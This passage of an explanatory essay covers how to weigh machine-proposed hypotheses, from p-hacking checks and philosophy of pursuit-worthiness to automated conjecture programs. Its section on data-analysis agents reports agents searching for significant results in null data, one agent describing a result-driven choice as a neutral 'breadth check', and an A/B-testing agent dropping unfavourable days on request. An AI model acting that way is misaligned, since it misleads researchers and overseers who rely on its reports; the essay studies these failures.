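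A machine-proposed hypothesis can raise the same problem. The allergy tablet for glaucoma was one of 60,000 pairings, so singling it out needed about 16 bits of evidence, and the shared protein provided none. But once a system has written a detailed case for one pairing, the reader is likely to judge whether the case is convincing and forget to ask why that pairing came up.

### Counting a machine's attempts

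Machines make the number of attempts easier to hide, since a user may see only the final answer. But a program can record everything it tries, which people rarely do. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, set up such a record for coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs. The agents looked for the best way to combine 23 forecasters' predictions of economic growth in the euro area. They could edit only one file, a fixed program scored each version, and a log recorded every attempt, including the failures.

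Shin ran the search three times, then scored each winning method once on held-out data, which the search had not used. Shin assembled these data, covering 2017 to 2025, only after the agents had finished. The table gives each method's typical error relative to that of a simple average of the forecasts, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

| Run | Attempts | Error on the data searched | Error on held-out data |
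|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 228 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.81 | 1.09 |

All three methods did worse on the held-out data, and the third did worse than the simple average. The second run's advantage shrank from 49% to 19%, and the remaining advantage could be luck, since its p-value was 0.13 with only 36 quarters to test on. Held-out data also lose their value if the agent revises its method after seeing the result. Shin warns that a language model may have been trained on text about the period, so data held out from the search may not be new to the model.

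A prediction avoids this last problem if it is fixed before anyone knows the outcome, as with Koide's tau mass. Researchers can do the same for an analysis by publicly registering the hypothesis and method before they collect data. This is harder to enforce when a language model produces the data, for instance by classifying thousands of documents, because a researcher can secretly try many prompts and then register the one that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering the analysis for a model that is not yet released, so that nobody can try it out beforehand.

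A shuffled-data control measures how often a system reports false patterns. If the question is whether a treatment works, the tester randomly reassigns the labels "treated" and "untreated" among the patients. This removes any real link between treatment and recovery but keeps the rest of the data realistic. The tester then gives the shuffled data to the same system with the same prompt, and repeats the process with many new shuffles. If the system reports an equally strong finding on 60 of 100 shuffled datasets, its finding on the real data is weak evidence. The control also accounts for all the system's hidden attempts, because the system makes them on the shuffled data too.

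### Do data-analysis agents search for significant results?

Current agents search for significant results when an open-ended request asks for something impressive. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated a randomised trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants. The programme had no effect on any of nine outcomes, each recorded after 6 and 12 months. The researchers asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the next study. The table gives the share of datasets for which each agent reported a p-value of 0.05 or less, and how many independent tests would produce at least one such result that often.

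| Agent | Reported a significant effect | Equivalent number of independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 76 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 15 |

An agent that ran one test on each of the 18 outcomes would find something significant about 60% of the time if the outcomes were independent, so GPT-6-Luna probably also searched through subgroups or alternative models. Its individual analyses were sound, and the false alarms came from choosing an analysis after looking at the results. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the same programs on fresh data with no effect, 4% to 6% of the results were significant, as they should be.

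They also tested GPT-6-Luna on data from three published economics studies. They shuffled the real treatment in two of them and added an imaginary one to the third. The agent reported a significant effect in 97% of 102 datasets.

The request for a compelling finding was a leading question, like the prompts that asked models to explain random numbers. Agents resist leading requests more when someone gives them a particular hypothesis. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises work by Asher and colleagues in which two agents analysed four published datasets that showed little or no effect. The agents' estimates stayed stable even when the user asked for significant results, and they refused direct requests for such results as misconduct. But they did search for such results when the user described the search as a way to report uncertainty. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize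 Research?* (2026) describes agents told to prefer whichever defensible result best matched a hypothesis. The share of estimates that clearly supported the hypothesis rose from 19% to 26% for one agent and from 23% to 25% for another, both within the margin of error. The first agent mainly changed how it reached its verdict, not its estimates.

These results are consistent if freedom to choose matters more than pressure. Asher and colleagues found more inflation where the study design left more choices open, and the agents in the simulated trial could pick any outcome.

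Telling a model to be harsh is not a safe way to screen out false patterns, because it can raise the model's threshold for evidence so high that it rejects real effects. Balani and Panda gave a model summaries of statistical results with different instructions and had a second model judge its conclusions. The first model wrongly cast doubt on a strong, genuine effect in 29 of 30 responses when told to be brutally critical, and in none when given a neutral instruction.

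An agent's assigned beliefs can also steer its search, though this effect seems to be fading. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) told agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that they held particular views, such as being for or against immigration. Each agent then tried 100 analyses of whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and reported one. The two sides tended to reach opposite conclusions, even on shuffled data. According to the logs, they differed in which analyses they tried, and differed even more in which ones they chose to report. Readers of the reports would not have seen this. Across four such questions, 86% of the reports passed a review by another model, and most human experts approved 31 of the 40 they checked.

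Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment and got similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched the pro- or anti-immigration view it had been assigned. But GPT-6-Luna had also found a significant effect in 98% of the trials where none existed, so it was still biased towards significant results, even without a bias towards the assigned view.

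Gunsilius and colleagues also propose a way to correct for the search. They rerun the agent on many random parts of the data and count how often it picks its original analysis again. If it does so more often when that analysis looks significant, its choice depended on the result. Let u be the reported p-value, $a_1$ the rate at which the agent picks the analysis again when its p-value is u or less, and $a_0$ the rate otherwise. The corrected p-value is

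$$p = \frac{u\,a_1}{u\,a_1 + (1-u)\,a_0}.$$

In one test, GPT-6-Luna analysed a well-known survey of fast-food restaurants and found that a higher minimum wage had increased employment, with a p-value of 0.025. It picked the same analysis again in 12.6% of the favourable reruns and 7.2% of the others, so the corrected value is

$$\frac{0.0252\times 0.126}{0.0252\times 0.126 + 0.9748\times 0.072} \approx 0.043.$$

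In the simulated trials, a test based on this method cut false alarms from 98% to 5%, but it also missed more real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect in 50% of trials, compared with 79% for a test chosen in advance. The method needs hundreds or thousands of reruns, and it works only if the agent returns to the same analysis reasonably often. It is poorly suited to a request to find anything interesting in a dataset, because the agent may never make the same proposal twice.

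An agent's own account of its search cannot replace such checks. GPT-6-Luna described its further regressions on the immigration data as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", but the reruns indicated that it was 2.4 times as likely to choose its analysis when the result was significant. Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with the most striking minimum-wage result, and its reruns showed no sign of selection, but it reported significant effects in 74% of the simulated trials.

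The user's attempts count as well. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes a system that helps staff compare two versions of a product. Some users asked the agent whether any seven-day period gave a significant result, or whether it could find a valid reason to remove an inconvenient date. In a number of sessions, the agent complied and recommended leaving out unfavourable days. The system's operators now audit completed sessions for this kind of search, including searches the user requested.

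## What makes an unproven idea worth pursuing?

An unproven idea is worth pursuing if the expected benefit of working on it outweighs the resources it would take. Many philosophers of science accept some version of this rule, but they disagree about which benefits count and whether anyone can estimate them in advance. Ruling out coincidence is only part of the estimate, because a formula may match a measurement too closely to be chance and still lead to no further discoveries.

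### The economy of research

In 1879, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce treated choosing research as an economic problem. He asked how to divide time or effort among several investigations when a more exact result requires more of it, as Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013) explains. In *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, Wible (1994) suggests that Peirce's short note could be called the first piece of modern scientific research in economics.

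Peirce argues in *§23. Economy of Research* that each further gain in precision adds less to the value of information and takes more resources than the last. For example, an experimenter needs four times as many measurements to halve the random error in an average, and sixteen times as many as at the start to halve it again. At some point, another day's work would be worth more on a different question.

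Nyrup, in *How Explanatory Reasoning Justifies Pursuit*, quotes Peirce's remark that "proposals for hypotheses inundate us in an overwhelming flood". Testing each one uses time, energy and money that could go to other ideas. Peirce thought the best hypothesis was the one that scientists could most easily refute if it was false, and that this mattered far more than whether it was likely to be true.

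An idea that is easy to refute takes little effort to test, but that alone doesn't make the test useful. With access to health records, an AI agent could refute thousands of arbitrary claims linking a drug to a disease, and doctors would learn almost nothing because nobody had believed those claims.

### Working on a theory without accepting it

In 1977, Larry Laudan argued that accepting a theory and pursuing it are separate decisions with different standards. He had noticed that scientists often worked on theories with serious problems even when a rival was better established. Early Copernican astronomy, the atomic theory and quantum mechanics were all in this position. If scientists should work only on theories they have reason to accept, the people who developed these theories were being irrational.

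Nyrup describes a case from particle physics. In the 1950s physicists assumed that the laws of nature treat left and right alike, a principle called parity conservation. But some decays seemed, judging by mass, to come from a single particle, which parity conservation ruled out. In 1956 T. D. Lee and C. N. Yang proposed that the weak force, which causes these decays, might violate the principle. Many of the physicists involved expected the idea to fail, and Richard Feynman bet Norman Ramsey $50 to $1 against it and lost. Someone had raised the same possibility earlier without attracting much interest, but Lee and Yang used it to solve a puzzle and suggested experiments to test it.

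Laudan proposed judging whether a theory is worth pursuing by how quickly it has been solving problems. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, object that this rate depends on how many people are working on the theory. General relativity made rapid progress for about a decade after 1915, stagnated from about 1925 to 1955, when it was outside the mainstream of physics, and then revived. By Laudan's criterion, it was not worth pursuing during those thirty years. The criterion also cannot rank new machine proposals, since none has solved anything yet.

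In 1976, Ernan McMullin instead asked whether an idea is likely to lead to interesting extensions, deal with a field's outstanding problems, unify separate areas or open up new ones. *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters* (Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris, 2025) quotes these questions as examples of how to judge an idea's promise. They suit new proposals better than Laudan's criterion does, but answering them requires predicting the future, and McMullin's list includes no way to weigh a high score on one against a low score on another.

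### Potential explanations

Nyrup argues that an idea's potential to explain things is a reason to pursue it, even if not a reason to believe it. Philosophers have long debated "inference to the best explanation", the practice of accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals. Critics say this resembles wishful thinking, because a hypothesis that would explain a lot if it were true may still be false. Nyrup avoids this problem by concluding only that the hypothesis is worth pursuing. Scientists want explanations as well as true statements, so learning that a more explanatory hypothesis is true would be worth more to them. If two hypotheses are alike in every other way, including their probability and the resources needed to test them, scientists should therefore test the more explanatory one.

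He compares the choice to a treasure hunt. A team knows that a treasure is equally likely to be in either of two caves, but it can search only one. If the first cave could hold twice as much treasure, the team should search it, even though the treasure is no more likely to be there.

This argument's weakness is that it assumes everything else is equal. Nyrup acknowledges that revising a hypothesis to unify more phenomena may make it less plausible, which can cancel out the gain. A language model can easily propose a theory that would explain memory, ageing and cancer if it were true. Someone who gives such a theory full credit for what it would explain, without also judging it less probable, will always prefer the proposal that would explain the most.

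Other reasons to pursue an idea also need not be evidence that it is true. *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* (Fleisher, 2022) lists testability, a useful analogy, and the suggestion of new research and experiments.

### Coherence and backup theories

Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer ask whether a young theory could one day form a coherent body of knowledge. They look for a programme for further work and the potential for explanatory power, consistency, and many logical connections among the theory's claims. *What Should We Do in Science?* explains that, because accepted theories sometimes fail, Šešelja and Straßer want science to keep alternatives that could replace an accepted theory in a crisis or eventually surpass it.

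Duerr and Fischer think this standard is too narrow because it covers only the virtues of a theory that scientists might someday accept. Researchers also learn from models that no one would accept as true descriptions, because they are known to grossly distort what they represent. Physicists, for example, study the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a grid of arrows that each point up or down. Economists and sociologists study Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which simple rules decide where people live.

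There is also more reason to pursue a theory as a backup than a single claim. If a trial shows that an allergy tablet slows vision loss in glaucoma, doctors gain a treatment, but not a replacement for any accepted theory of the disease.

### Weighing virtues against costs

Duerr and Fischer combine these ideas in what they call the virtue-economic account, which weighs an idea's benefits against the mental effort of working on it. The benefits are the theoretical virtues the idea has or might develop, including accuracy, explanatory power, consistency, fertility and the ability to connect separate phenomena. An idea takes less effort to pursue if it is simple, fits with established knowledge, resembles something scientists already understand, or comes with a plan for further work. In *Pursuitworthy Experiments*, Fischer (2026) extends the account to experiments, with virtues such as a clear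 signal, precision and a simple design.

Scientists can agree about a theory's virtues and still weigh them differently. Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr both thought quantum mechanics predicted results accurately, but Einstein gave more weight to what he saw as its poor fit with the rest of physics and its lack of internal coherence. Duerr and Fischer accept such disagreement as rational. To keep the weights from being arbitrary, they ask a competent and impartial judge to compare them with past theories the judge considers exemplary, such as relativity or Bohr's model of the atom, and with broader views about what science should achieve. The judge then adjusts all three until they are consistent.

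Using famous successes to set the weights creates a selection problem. Relativity unified separate phenomena, but Arthur Eddington's theory of the constants of physics would have done so too if it had been right. Testing whether unifying power predicts success also requires knowing how many failed theories seemed to offer it. Few people choose failures as their exemplars, so the resulting weights could be consistent but wrong.

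Curtis-Trudel and colleagues make a different objection, that it is a mistake to count only mental effort. Time, money and equipment also matter, and AI systems often save these. Duerr and Fischer do describe their account as idealised, and they hope to extend it to material resources.

*Sins of inquiry* (2022) takes a rival approach, treating research as asking and answering questions and criticising projects that break the norms for doing so. Duerr and Fischer reply that most projects have some faults, so a funder with several flawed proposals still needs a way to compare them.

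### Are there any general criteria?

In *What Should We Do in Science?* (2022), Jamie Shaw doubts that even minimal criteria for deciding which ideas to pursue could apply everywhere. The argument builds on the work of Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher who opposed fixed rules of scientific method. Scientists judge a new idea by their current theories and standards, but research on the idea may overturn these. The right ones to use would be those that exist after the research, so scientists can tell only in retrospect whether it was worth doing. Feyerabend's example was Galileo, whose work clashed with much of what his contemporaries accepted. A rule that required new ideas to fit existing knowledge would have excluded his work.

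A related argument is that nobody can predict a radically new concept, because describing it would mean having already invented it.

Virmajoki (2023), in *Pursuitworthiness in the Scheme of Futures*, responds that people can plan for several possible futures of science without knowing which will happen. They can also see that an experiment is worth doing without predicting its result. *What Should We Do in Science?* gives the example of fusion power. Nobody knows whether it will be commercially useful, but researchers can have good reason to expect their experiments to answer the question.

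Shaw's argument is strongest against criteria that require agreement with current theories. It is weaker against estimates of how long a test will take, because scientists can often make these without knowing where the field is going. The argument also applies mainly to ideas that could change a field's standards. A trial of the allergy tablet would not change how eye specialists measure vision, whatever its result. Shaw also tries to identify contexts in which criteria make research more efficient.

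### The formula and a worked example

Curtis-Trudel and colleagues express the economic view as a formula. They build on one of Nyrup's, which left out the cost. Pursuing a hypothesis can end in one of three ways: researchers accept it, reject it or remain undecided. If $p$ is the probability of each outcome given that they pursue it, $V$ is its value for knowledge and $C$ is the practical cost of reaching it, then the pursuit-worthiness $W$ is

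$$W = p_{\text{accept}}(V_{\text{accept}} - C_{\text{accept}}) + p_{\text{reject}}(V_{\text{reject}} - C_{\text{reject}}) + p_{\text{undecided}}(V_{\text{undecided}} - C_{\text{undecided}}).$$

Suppose a hypothesis is worth 100 if researchers come to accept it, 1 if they reject it and 0 if they remain undecided, and that the work of investigating it takes 2 off that value in every case. The table compares a hopeful estimate of the probabilities with a more sceptical one.

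| Outcome | Value | Hopeful probability | Contribution | Sceptical probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 100 | 0.02 | 2.00 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| Reject | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.899 | 0.90 |
| Undecided | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Cost | | | −2.00 | | −2.00 |
| Pursuit-worthiness | | | +0.88 | | −1.00 |

Under both estimates, the hypothesis will almost certainly not be accepted, but they lead to opposite decisions. If the chance of remaining undecided stays at 10%, the project breaks even at about a 1.1% chance of acceptance. Someone reading a well-written proposal would struggle to tell whether its chances are 2% or 0.1%.

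The value of a rejection also matters. In the hopeful estimate, the possible acceptance only offsets the work, and the whole surplus of 0.88 comes from the value of learning that the hypothesis is false. That value is high if many people believe the hypothesis or rejecting it would be surprising. Duerr and Fischer mention the search for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists expected to learn a lot whether they found the particle or ruled it out. For an arbitrary drug-disease pairing, a rejection is worth close to nothing, and the hopeful estimate falls to zero.

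The formula allows a separate cost for each outcome because some ideas are easy to refute but hard to confirm. Suppose an early test exposes most false hypotheses at a cost of 0.5, accepting one requires further studies that bring the total to 20, and remaining undecided still costs 2. The expected cost in the sceptical case is then

$$0.001\times 20 + 0.899\times 0.5 + 0.10\times 2 \approx 0.67,$$

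and the score rises from −1.00 to +0.33. This is Peirce's preference for hypotheses that are easy to refute, and it depends on the rejection being worth something.

Curtis-Trudel and colleagues' formula gives accepting a hypothesis the same value whether the hypothesis is true or false. Suppose 1% of hypotheses are true, and a test leads researchers to accept 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. They will accept 0.8% of all hypotheses correctly and 4.95% wrongly. If every acceptance is worth 100 units, the test adds 5.75 to the expected value. Nyrup's version values correct and wrong acceptances separately. If a correct one is worth 100 units and a wrong one does 20 units of harm, the test changes the expected value by 0.80 − 0.99 = −0.19. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues mention this refinement but leave it out for simplicity. The distinction matters for machine proposals because,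 when few proposals are true, most of the accepted ones will be false unless the test is strict.

Nobody can measure these values exactly, and the numbers here are only illustrative. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues use the formula to separate the ways a new method can make an idea more worth pursuing, and they don't claim that scientists make such calculations. A positive score doesn't justify a project if the same money would do more good elsewhere.

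### When is a machine's suggestion a reason?

An AI system can give researchers a reason to pursue an idea by showing that it is plausible, by finding one that would be valuable if true, or by making the research faster. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues illustrate all three with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its predictions are often plausible given what biologists know about how proteins fold. A predicted shape can suggest how a protein works or which experiment to do next. A prediction takes seconds, while determining a structure in the laboratory can take weeks or months. A public database now holds more than 214 million predictions.

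Lower costs can change which ideas are worth pursuing even if the evidence stays the same. Suppose a laboratory has a budget of 5 and a hundred ideas that cost 5 each. The best is worth 10 and the others are worth 6 each, so the laboratory should spend its budget on the best. If an AI system cuts the cost of the others to 0.5 each, the laboratory can instead pursue ten of them, which are worth 60 in total.

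A system's suggestion makes an idea more plausible only if the system is more likely to suggest an idea when it is good than when it is bad. In the worked example, raising the chance of acceptance from 0.1% to 2% would turn a poor project into a good one. The suggestion alone could justify that increase if the system were about 20 times as likely to propose an idea that researchers would later accept as one they would not.

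People can inspect the calculations behind a neural network's suggestion, but they usually can't translate them into an argument they understand. Philosophers call such a system opaque. Eamon Duede argues that opacity need not matter if researchers use the output only to decide what to investigate. It would matter if they presented the output as a finding, because they would then have to justify it. But if the output leads them to a claim they can prove or test independently, the proof or test alone justifies the claim.

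One of Duede's examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometric properties were connected with its signature, a whole number that comes from algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, which suggested that a connection existed. They then measured how much each input affected the prediction and found that three had the most effect. They formed a conjecture from these three, found counterexamples, revised it and proved the revised version. Readers can check the proof without knowing anything about the network.

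Duede's other example is a network that predicted where aftershocks would follow an earthquake. It scored 0.85 on a common measure of such predictions, the chance that a randomly chosen place with an aftershock is rated higher than a randomly chosen place without one. The best existing theory scored 0.583, and guessing would score 0.5. Researchers compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three quantities geophysicists had not thought relevant explained nearly all the variation in them. This gave them a reason to revise the theory, but the revised theory still has to be justified by the usual standards of geophysics.

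Duede thinks a network's success on data held back from its training is enough to guide which ideas researchers pursue. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues agree that this success helps but say it may not carry over to new cases. A network can rely on a shortcut, such as a feature that happens to go with the right answer in the available data, and shortcuts are harder to notice when researchers can't see how the network reaches its answers. So researchers also need to ask whether the suggestion makes sense given what they know about the subject.

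Duede's argument is harder to apply to a language model that writes hypotheses. The networks in his examples made thousands of predictions that researchers could compare with known answers. Researchers have no known answer to compare with a hypothesis about an unstudied drug, and a model's score on other tasks is only indirect evidence about its hypotheses. Also, the knot and earthquake networks only showed that there was something to find, and people who knew the subject then worked out the hypotheses.

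### Illusions of pursuit-worthiness

Curtis-Trudel and colleagues warn that AI can make ideas look more worth pursuing than they are, even if nobody accepts anything false. They describe three risks, each distorting a different part of the formula.

Spurious plausibility makes an idea look more likely to succeed than it is. For instance, AlphaFold can show a stable shape for part of a protein that has no fixed shape, and biologists may then design experiments around a structure that doesn't exist. In the worked example, the same mistake would be to put the chance of success at 2% instead of 0.1%.

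Illusory fertility exaggerates what would follow from success. If the hypothesis in the hopeful estimate is worth 10 instead of 100, its score falls from +0.88 to −0.92, although its probability hasn't changed. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues consider this risk more speculative, but they cite a study by Si and colleagues in which experts carried out research ideas and got less promising results from a language model's ideas than from other experts' ideas.

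Researchers fall into an efficiency trap when they choose projects because AI makes them quick. Suppose an AI system appears to cut the cost of the sceptical project from 2 to 0.1. Its score rises to +0.90, slightly higher than the hopeful estimate, even though its chance of acceptance is still one in a thousand. The improvement is real if 0.1 is the full cost, but if interpreting and checking the output adds another 1.5, the score is −0.60. A choice that saves time now can also waste time later. Some structural biologists worry that accurate predictions of protein shapes will draw effort away from understanding how proteins fold, leaving the field with weaker theories. The formula can include such losses, but researchers deciding what to do next month are unlikely to count them.

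### Recommendations that change research

A system that recommends research topics can change the research it is supposed to predict. Khosrowi raises this concern in *Automating Pursuitworthiness* about systems that predict discoveries or suggest what scientists should study. Some of these systems represent past papers as a network of concepts and predict which two unconnected concepts will appear together in a future paper. Developers can test them by hiding later papers and checking whether the predicted connections appear there. Researchers wrote those papers without seeing the predictions, so accuracy on this test shows that the system has learned something about how research develops.

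A system's accuracy is harder to interpret once scientists see its predictions. Khosrowi compares this to an economic model whose prediction of trouble at a bank leads customers to withdraw their money, which causes the trouble. A prediction can also prevent what it predicts, as when people avoid contact because of an epidemic forecast and fewer fall ill. Researchers might follow a recommendation because it looks promising, or avoid it because they expect too much competition. If a system predicts 100 new connections and scientists later study 60 of them, it may have identified good topics or may only have persuaded people to work on them.

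Khosrowi distinguishes five effects that such a system could have:

- **Acceleration:** scientists make discoveries sooner that they would have made anyway.
- **Expansion:** they pursue worthwhile ideas that they would otherwise have missed.
- **Misdirection:** they take up ideas that are not worth pursuing.
- **Foreclosure:** they neglect worthwhile ideas that they would have pursued without the system.
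- **Prevention:** they avoid projects that would have wasted their time.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether recommendations expand research or misdirect it. Foreclosure is especially hard to detect because nobody sees the results of research that never happened. Khosrowi suggests that measuring these effects may take sophisticated experiments. An experimenter could generate 200 recommendations, publish a random half and keep the rest secret. If scientists then study 60 of the published topics and 20 of the secret ones, publishing the recommendations probably caused about 40 extra projects. Someone would still have to judge whether those projects were worth doing.

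This problem affects predictions about scientists more than predictions about nature. If a system recommends a drug and doctors test it, the recommendation has influenced which drug they chose but not whether the drug works. The success rate of recommended drugs in well-run trials is therefore more informative than the rate at which scientists take the advice. It would not reveal foreclosure, however, because it leaves out the drugs that doctors stopped considering.

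Even on old data, it may be unclear what a system has learned to predict. Scientists may combine two topics because the connection is promising, because funders favour it, or because influential researchers in the two fields know each other. Khosrowi warns against concluding that a project is good because scientists are likely to do it. Some developers deliberately look for ideas that scientists are unlikely to consider, but many such ideas are neglected for good reason. Whichever ideas they look for, developers need a separate standard for what is worth pursuing.

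Khosrowi also doubts that these systems can suggest ideas far from existing concepts, since they learn from published work. They may miss research that nobody published or that uses unfamiliar vocabulary. If a few systems advise many scientists, they could also make research more uniform. These risks are unmeasured, and Khosrowi acknowledges that it is unclear whether scientists will adopt the systems widely. Human advisers can cause similar problems, since grant panels and senior scientists also favour familiar ideas and influence what others study.

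Khosrowi's last concern is about values. Choosing which diseases to study, for example, requires a judgement about what people need, and some philosophers think that only people can make a discovery significant by deciding that it matters. Khosrowi objects to having people set the goals and machines find the best way to reach them, because researchers often discover their goals along the way. Research on machine learning, for instance, raised questions about bias and fairness that became research topics. In terms of the formula, people cannot always fix the values before a machine starts estimating the probabilities and costs, because the work may change what they think an answer is worth.

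## What makes a true conjecture interesting?

A true conjecture interests mathematicians if it helps with a question they already have or reveals a structure they did not expect. Since the 1950s, researchers have written programs to recognise such conjectures in advance, with limited success. Mathematics is a good place to study fruitfulness because a proof settles whether a statement is true, and researchers can then ask separately whether it was worth proving.

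### Too many theorems

In the late 1950s the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that generated statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "if … then", and kept those it could prove. Larson reports in *A Survey of Research in Automated Mathematical Conjecture-Making* that 14,000 of the program's statements passed its filters for triviality, including 1,000 theorems. Larson and Van Cleemput (2015) recount in *Automated Conjecturing I* that Wang found the output so large that he did not try to analyse it. He suggested that a later program might look for "deep" theorems, which are short but have only long proofs.

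In the mid-1970s Douglas Lenat gave his program AM (Automated Mathematician) 115 elementary concepts, such as sets, and 242 rules of thumb for developing them. AM scored each possible next task and carried out the highest-scoring one. *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, a 2000 survey by Colton, Bundy and Walsh, describes one rule that made a concept more interesting if AM had reached it in more than one way, and another that made it dull if several attempts had produced few examples. AM arrived at prime numbers and at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

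Lenat's *Evaluating AM* (1978) counts about 200 new concepts from the program. About 130 were acceptable, including about two dozen significant ones, and the rest were "real losers". One of these was an operation that checks whether two things are equal and then inserts the answer, "true" or "false", into an unrelated set. The operation is well defined, but nobody has a use for it.

Sources disagree about how much of the judgement was AM's own. *Evaluating AM* attributes all of AM's reported discoveries to unguided runs, while Colton and colleagues write that AM relied heavily on its user, who could steer it by naming a concept. In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) criticised the program's techniques as obscure despite its impressive performance. Some of the published rules depended on undefined terms such as "structurally similar", so unexplained procedures may account for much of AM's performance.

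In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown argued that AM succeeded partly because it represented concepts as short programs in Lisp, and many short Lisp programs happen to resemble mathematical ideas. For example, an observer can interpret a program as multiplication if it makes a list whose length is the product of two other lists' lengths. Lenat conceded that any system that generated enough short Lisp programs would produce some that looked equally sophisticated.

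### A bound that beats the others

Siemion Fajtlowicz's Graffiti, from the mid-1980s, was the first program whose conjectures led to published mathematical research. It proposed inequalities between numbers that describe a mathematical object, usually a graph, which is a set of points with lines joining some of them. One example is the independence number, the largest number of points one can choose with no two joined. It is hard to compute for large graphs, so mathematicians look for bounds on it.

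Early versions of Graffiti produced thousands of statements. Fajtlowicz solved this problem with a rule he called the Dalmatian heuristic. The program keeps a proposed bound only if it holds for every stored graph and beats all earlier bounds on at least one graph. *The Optimist* (2024) quotes Fajtlowicz as calling any other proposal "non-informative".

Suppose the program is searching for lower bounds on the independence number and has stored two graphs, a path of four points in a row and a star with a central point joined to three others. It evaluates the average distance between points, the radius (the fewest steps within which some point can reach all the others) and the maximum degree (the most lines meeting at any point).

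| Graph | Independence number | Average distance | Radius | Maximum degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 2 | 1.67 | 2 | 2 |
| Star | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Triangle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The program first accepts the average distance, which is below the independence number for both stored graphs. It then accepts the radius, which gives a better bound for the path. It next accepts the maximum degree, which equals the independence number for both graphs and so makes the other two bounds redundant. Someone then finds a counterexample, the triangle, which has maximum degree 2 but independence number 1. The program stores the triangle, drops the false bound and restores both of the others, because the radius is better for the path and the average distance is better for the star.

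Graffiti had proposed these two bounds before Fajtlowicz added the heuristic. Fan Chung proved that the bound for average distance holds for every connected graph, and Paul Erdős, Michael Saks and Vera Sós proved the same of the bound for the radius. Under the heuristic, the program can never hold more bounds of one kind than it has stored graphs, which prevents a flood like Wang's.

By 2000, more than 60 papers had investigated Graffiti's conjectures. Larson attributes this to the program's subject, because it produced bounds for quantities that mathematicians already wanted to bound. Fajtlowicz disagreed. The number of papers also reflects his own work, since he removed conjectures he could easily prove and sent promising ones to graph theorists. Larson also notes that a mathematician may work on a conjecture for the same reason people do crosswords.

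### Measures of interestingness

Colton and colleagues compared AM, Graffiti and three other programs and found six ways of estimating interest. The examples below include GT, a graph theory program by Susan Epstein, and HR, which Colton's team built.

| Measure | How a program used it |
|---|---|
| Plausibility | Graffiti rejected an inequality if any stored graph contradicted it |
| Novelty | Graffiti rejected a bound that added nothing to earlier ones |
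| Surprise | HR favoured equivalences between concepts with little shared ancestry |
| Applicability | GT dropped a property if it could find few graphs that had it |
| Comprehensibility | HR preferred concepts built from fewer earlier ones |
| Utility | AM and GT concentrated on concepts the user had chosen |

Measures of interestingness can give opposite results. The concept of an even prime has only one example, 2. One program might rate the concept as uninteresting because it has so few examples, while another might rate it as interesting because it leads to the conjecture that 2 is the only even prime.

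HR found, for instance, that if the sum of a number's divisors is prime, then so is the number of divisors. The 5 divisors of 16 (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16) add up to 31, and both 5 and 31 are prime. The theorem is easy to understand and mildly surprising, but Larson points out that HR's developers did not claim its results advanced any open question. The measures are better at removing dull statements than at finding important ones. According to Colton and colleagues, this is because a program must judge a statement immediately, while its importance may appear much later. They suggest that Fermat's last theorem could have ended up in a textbook appendix if it had been easy to prove.

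### Formulas, knots and elliptic curves

The Ramanujan Machine, which Raayoni and colleagues described in *Generating conjectures on fundamental constants with the Ramanujan Machine* (2021), searches for formulas for constants such as π and e. It computes many continued fractions, compares them with simple expressions containing the constant, and rechecks any match to more digits to rule out coincidence. One result was

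$$\frac{e}{e-2} = 4-\cfrac{1}{5-\cfrac{2}{6-\cfrac{3}{7-\cdots}}}.$$

Several of the formulas were simple to prove, while others were still unproved when the paper appeared. The number theorist Frank Calegari objected that early examples were already known or followed easily from classical results. The formulas became more interesting in 2024, when the same group reported that thousands of them fit into a single structure, which it called a conservative matrix field. The group used this structure to generalise Roger Apéry's proof that the sum of 1/n³ over all positive whole numbers is irrational.

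The knot theorem that Duede discusses came from a collaboration between mathematicians and Google DeepMind, published in 2021. After a neural network had pointed to three geometric quantities, the mathematicians combined them into a new one, the natural slope, and noticed that it is close to twice the signature. They first conjectured that the gap is limited by the knot's volume, which is the volume of the space around it in a particular geometry. Counterexamples led them to add another quantity, the injectivity radius, which is small where that space is tightly pinched. They proved that

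$$|2\sigma - \text{slope}| \le c\,\frac{\text{volume}}{(\text{injectivity radius})^3},$$

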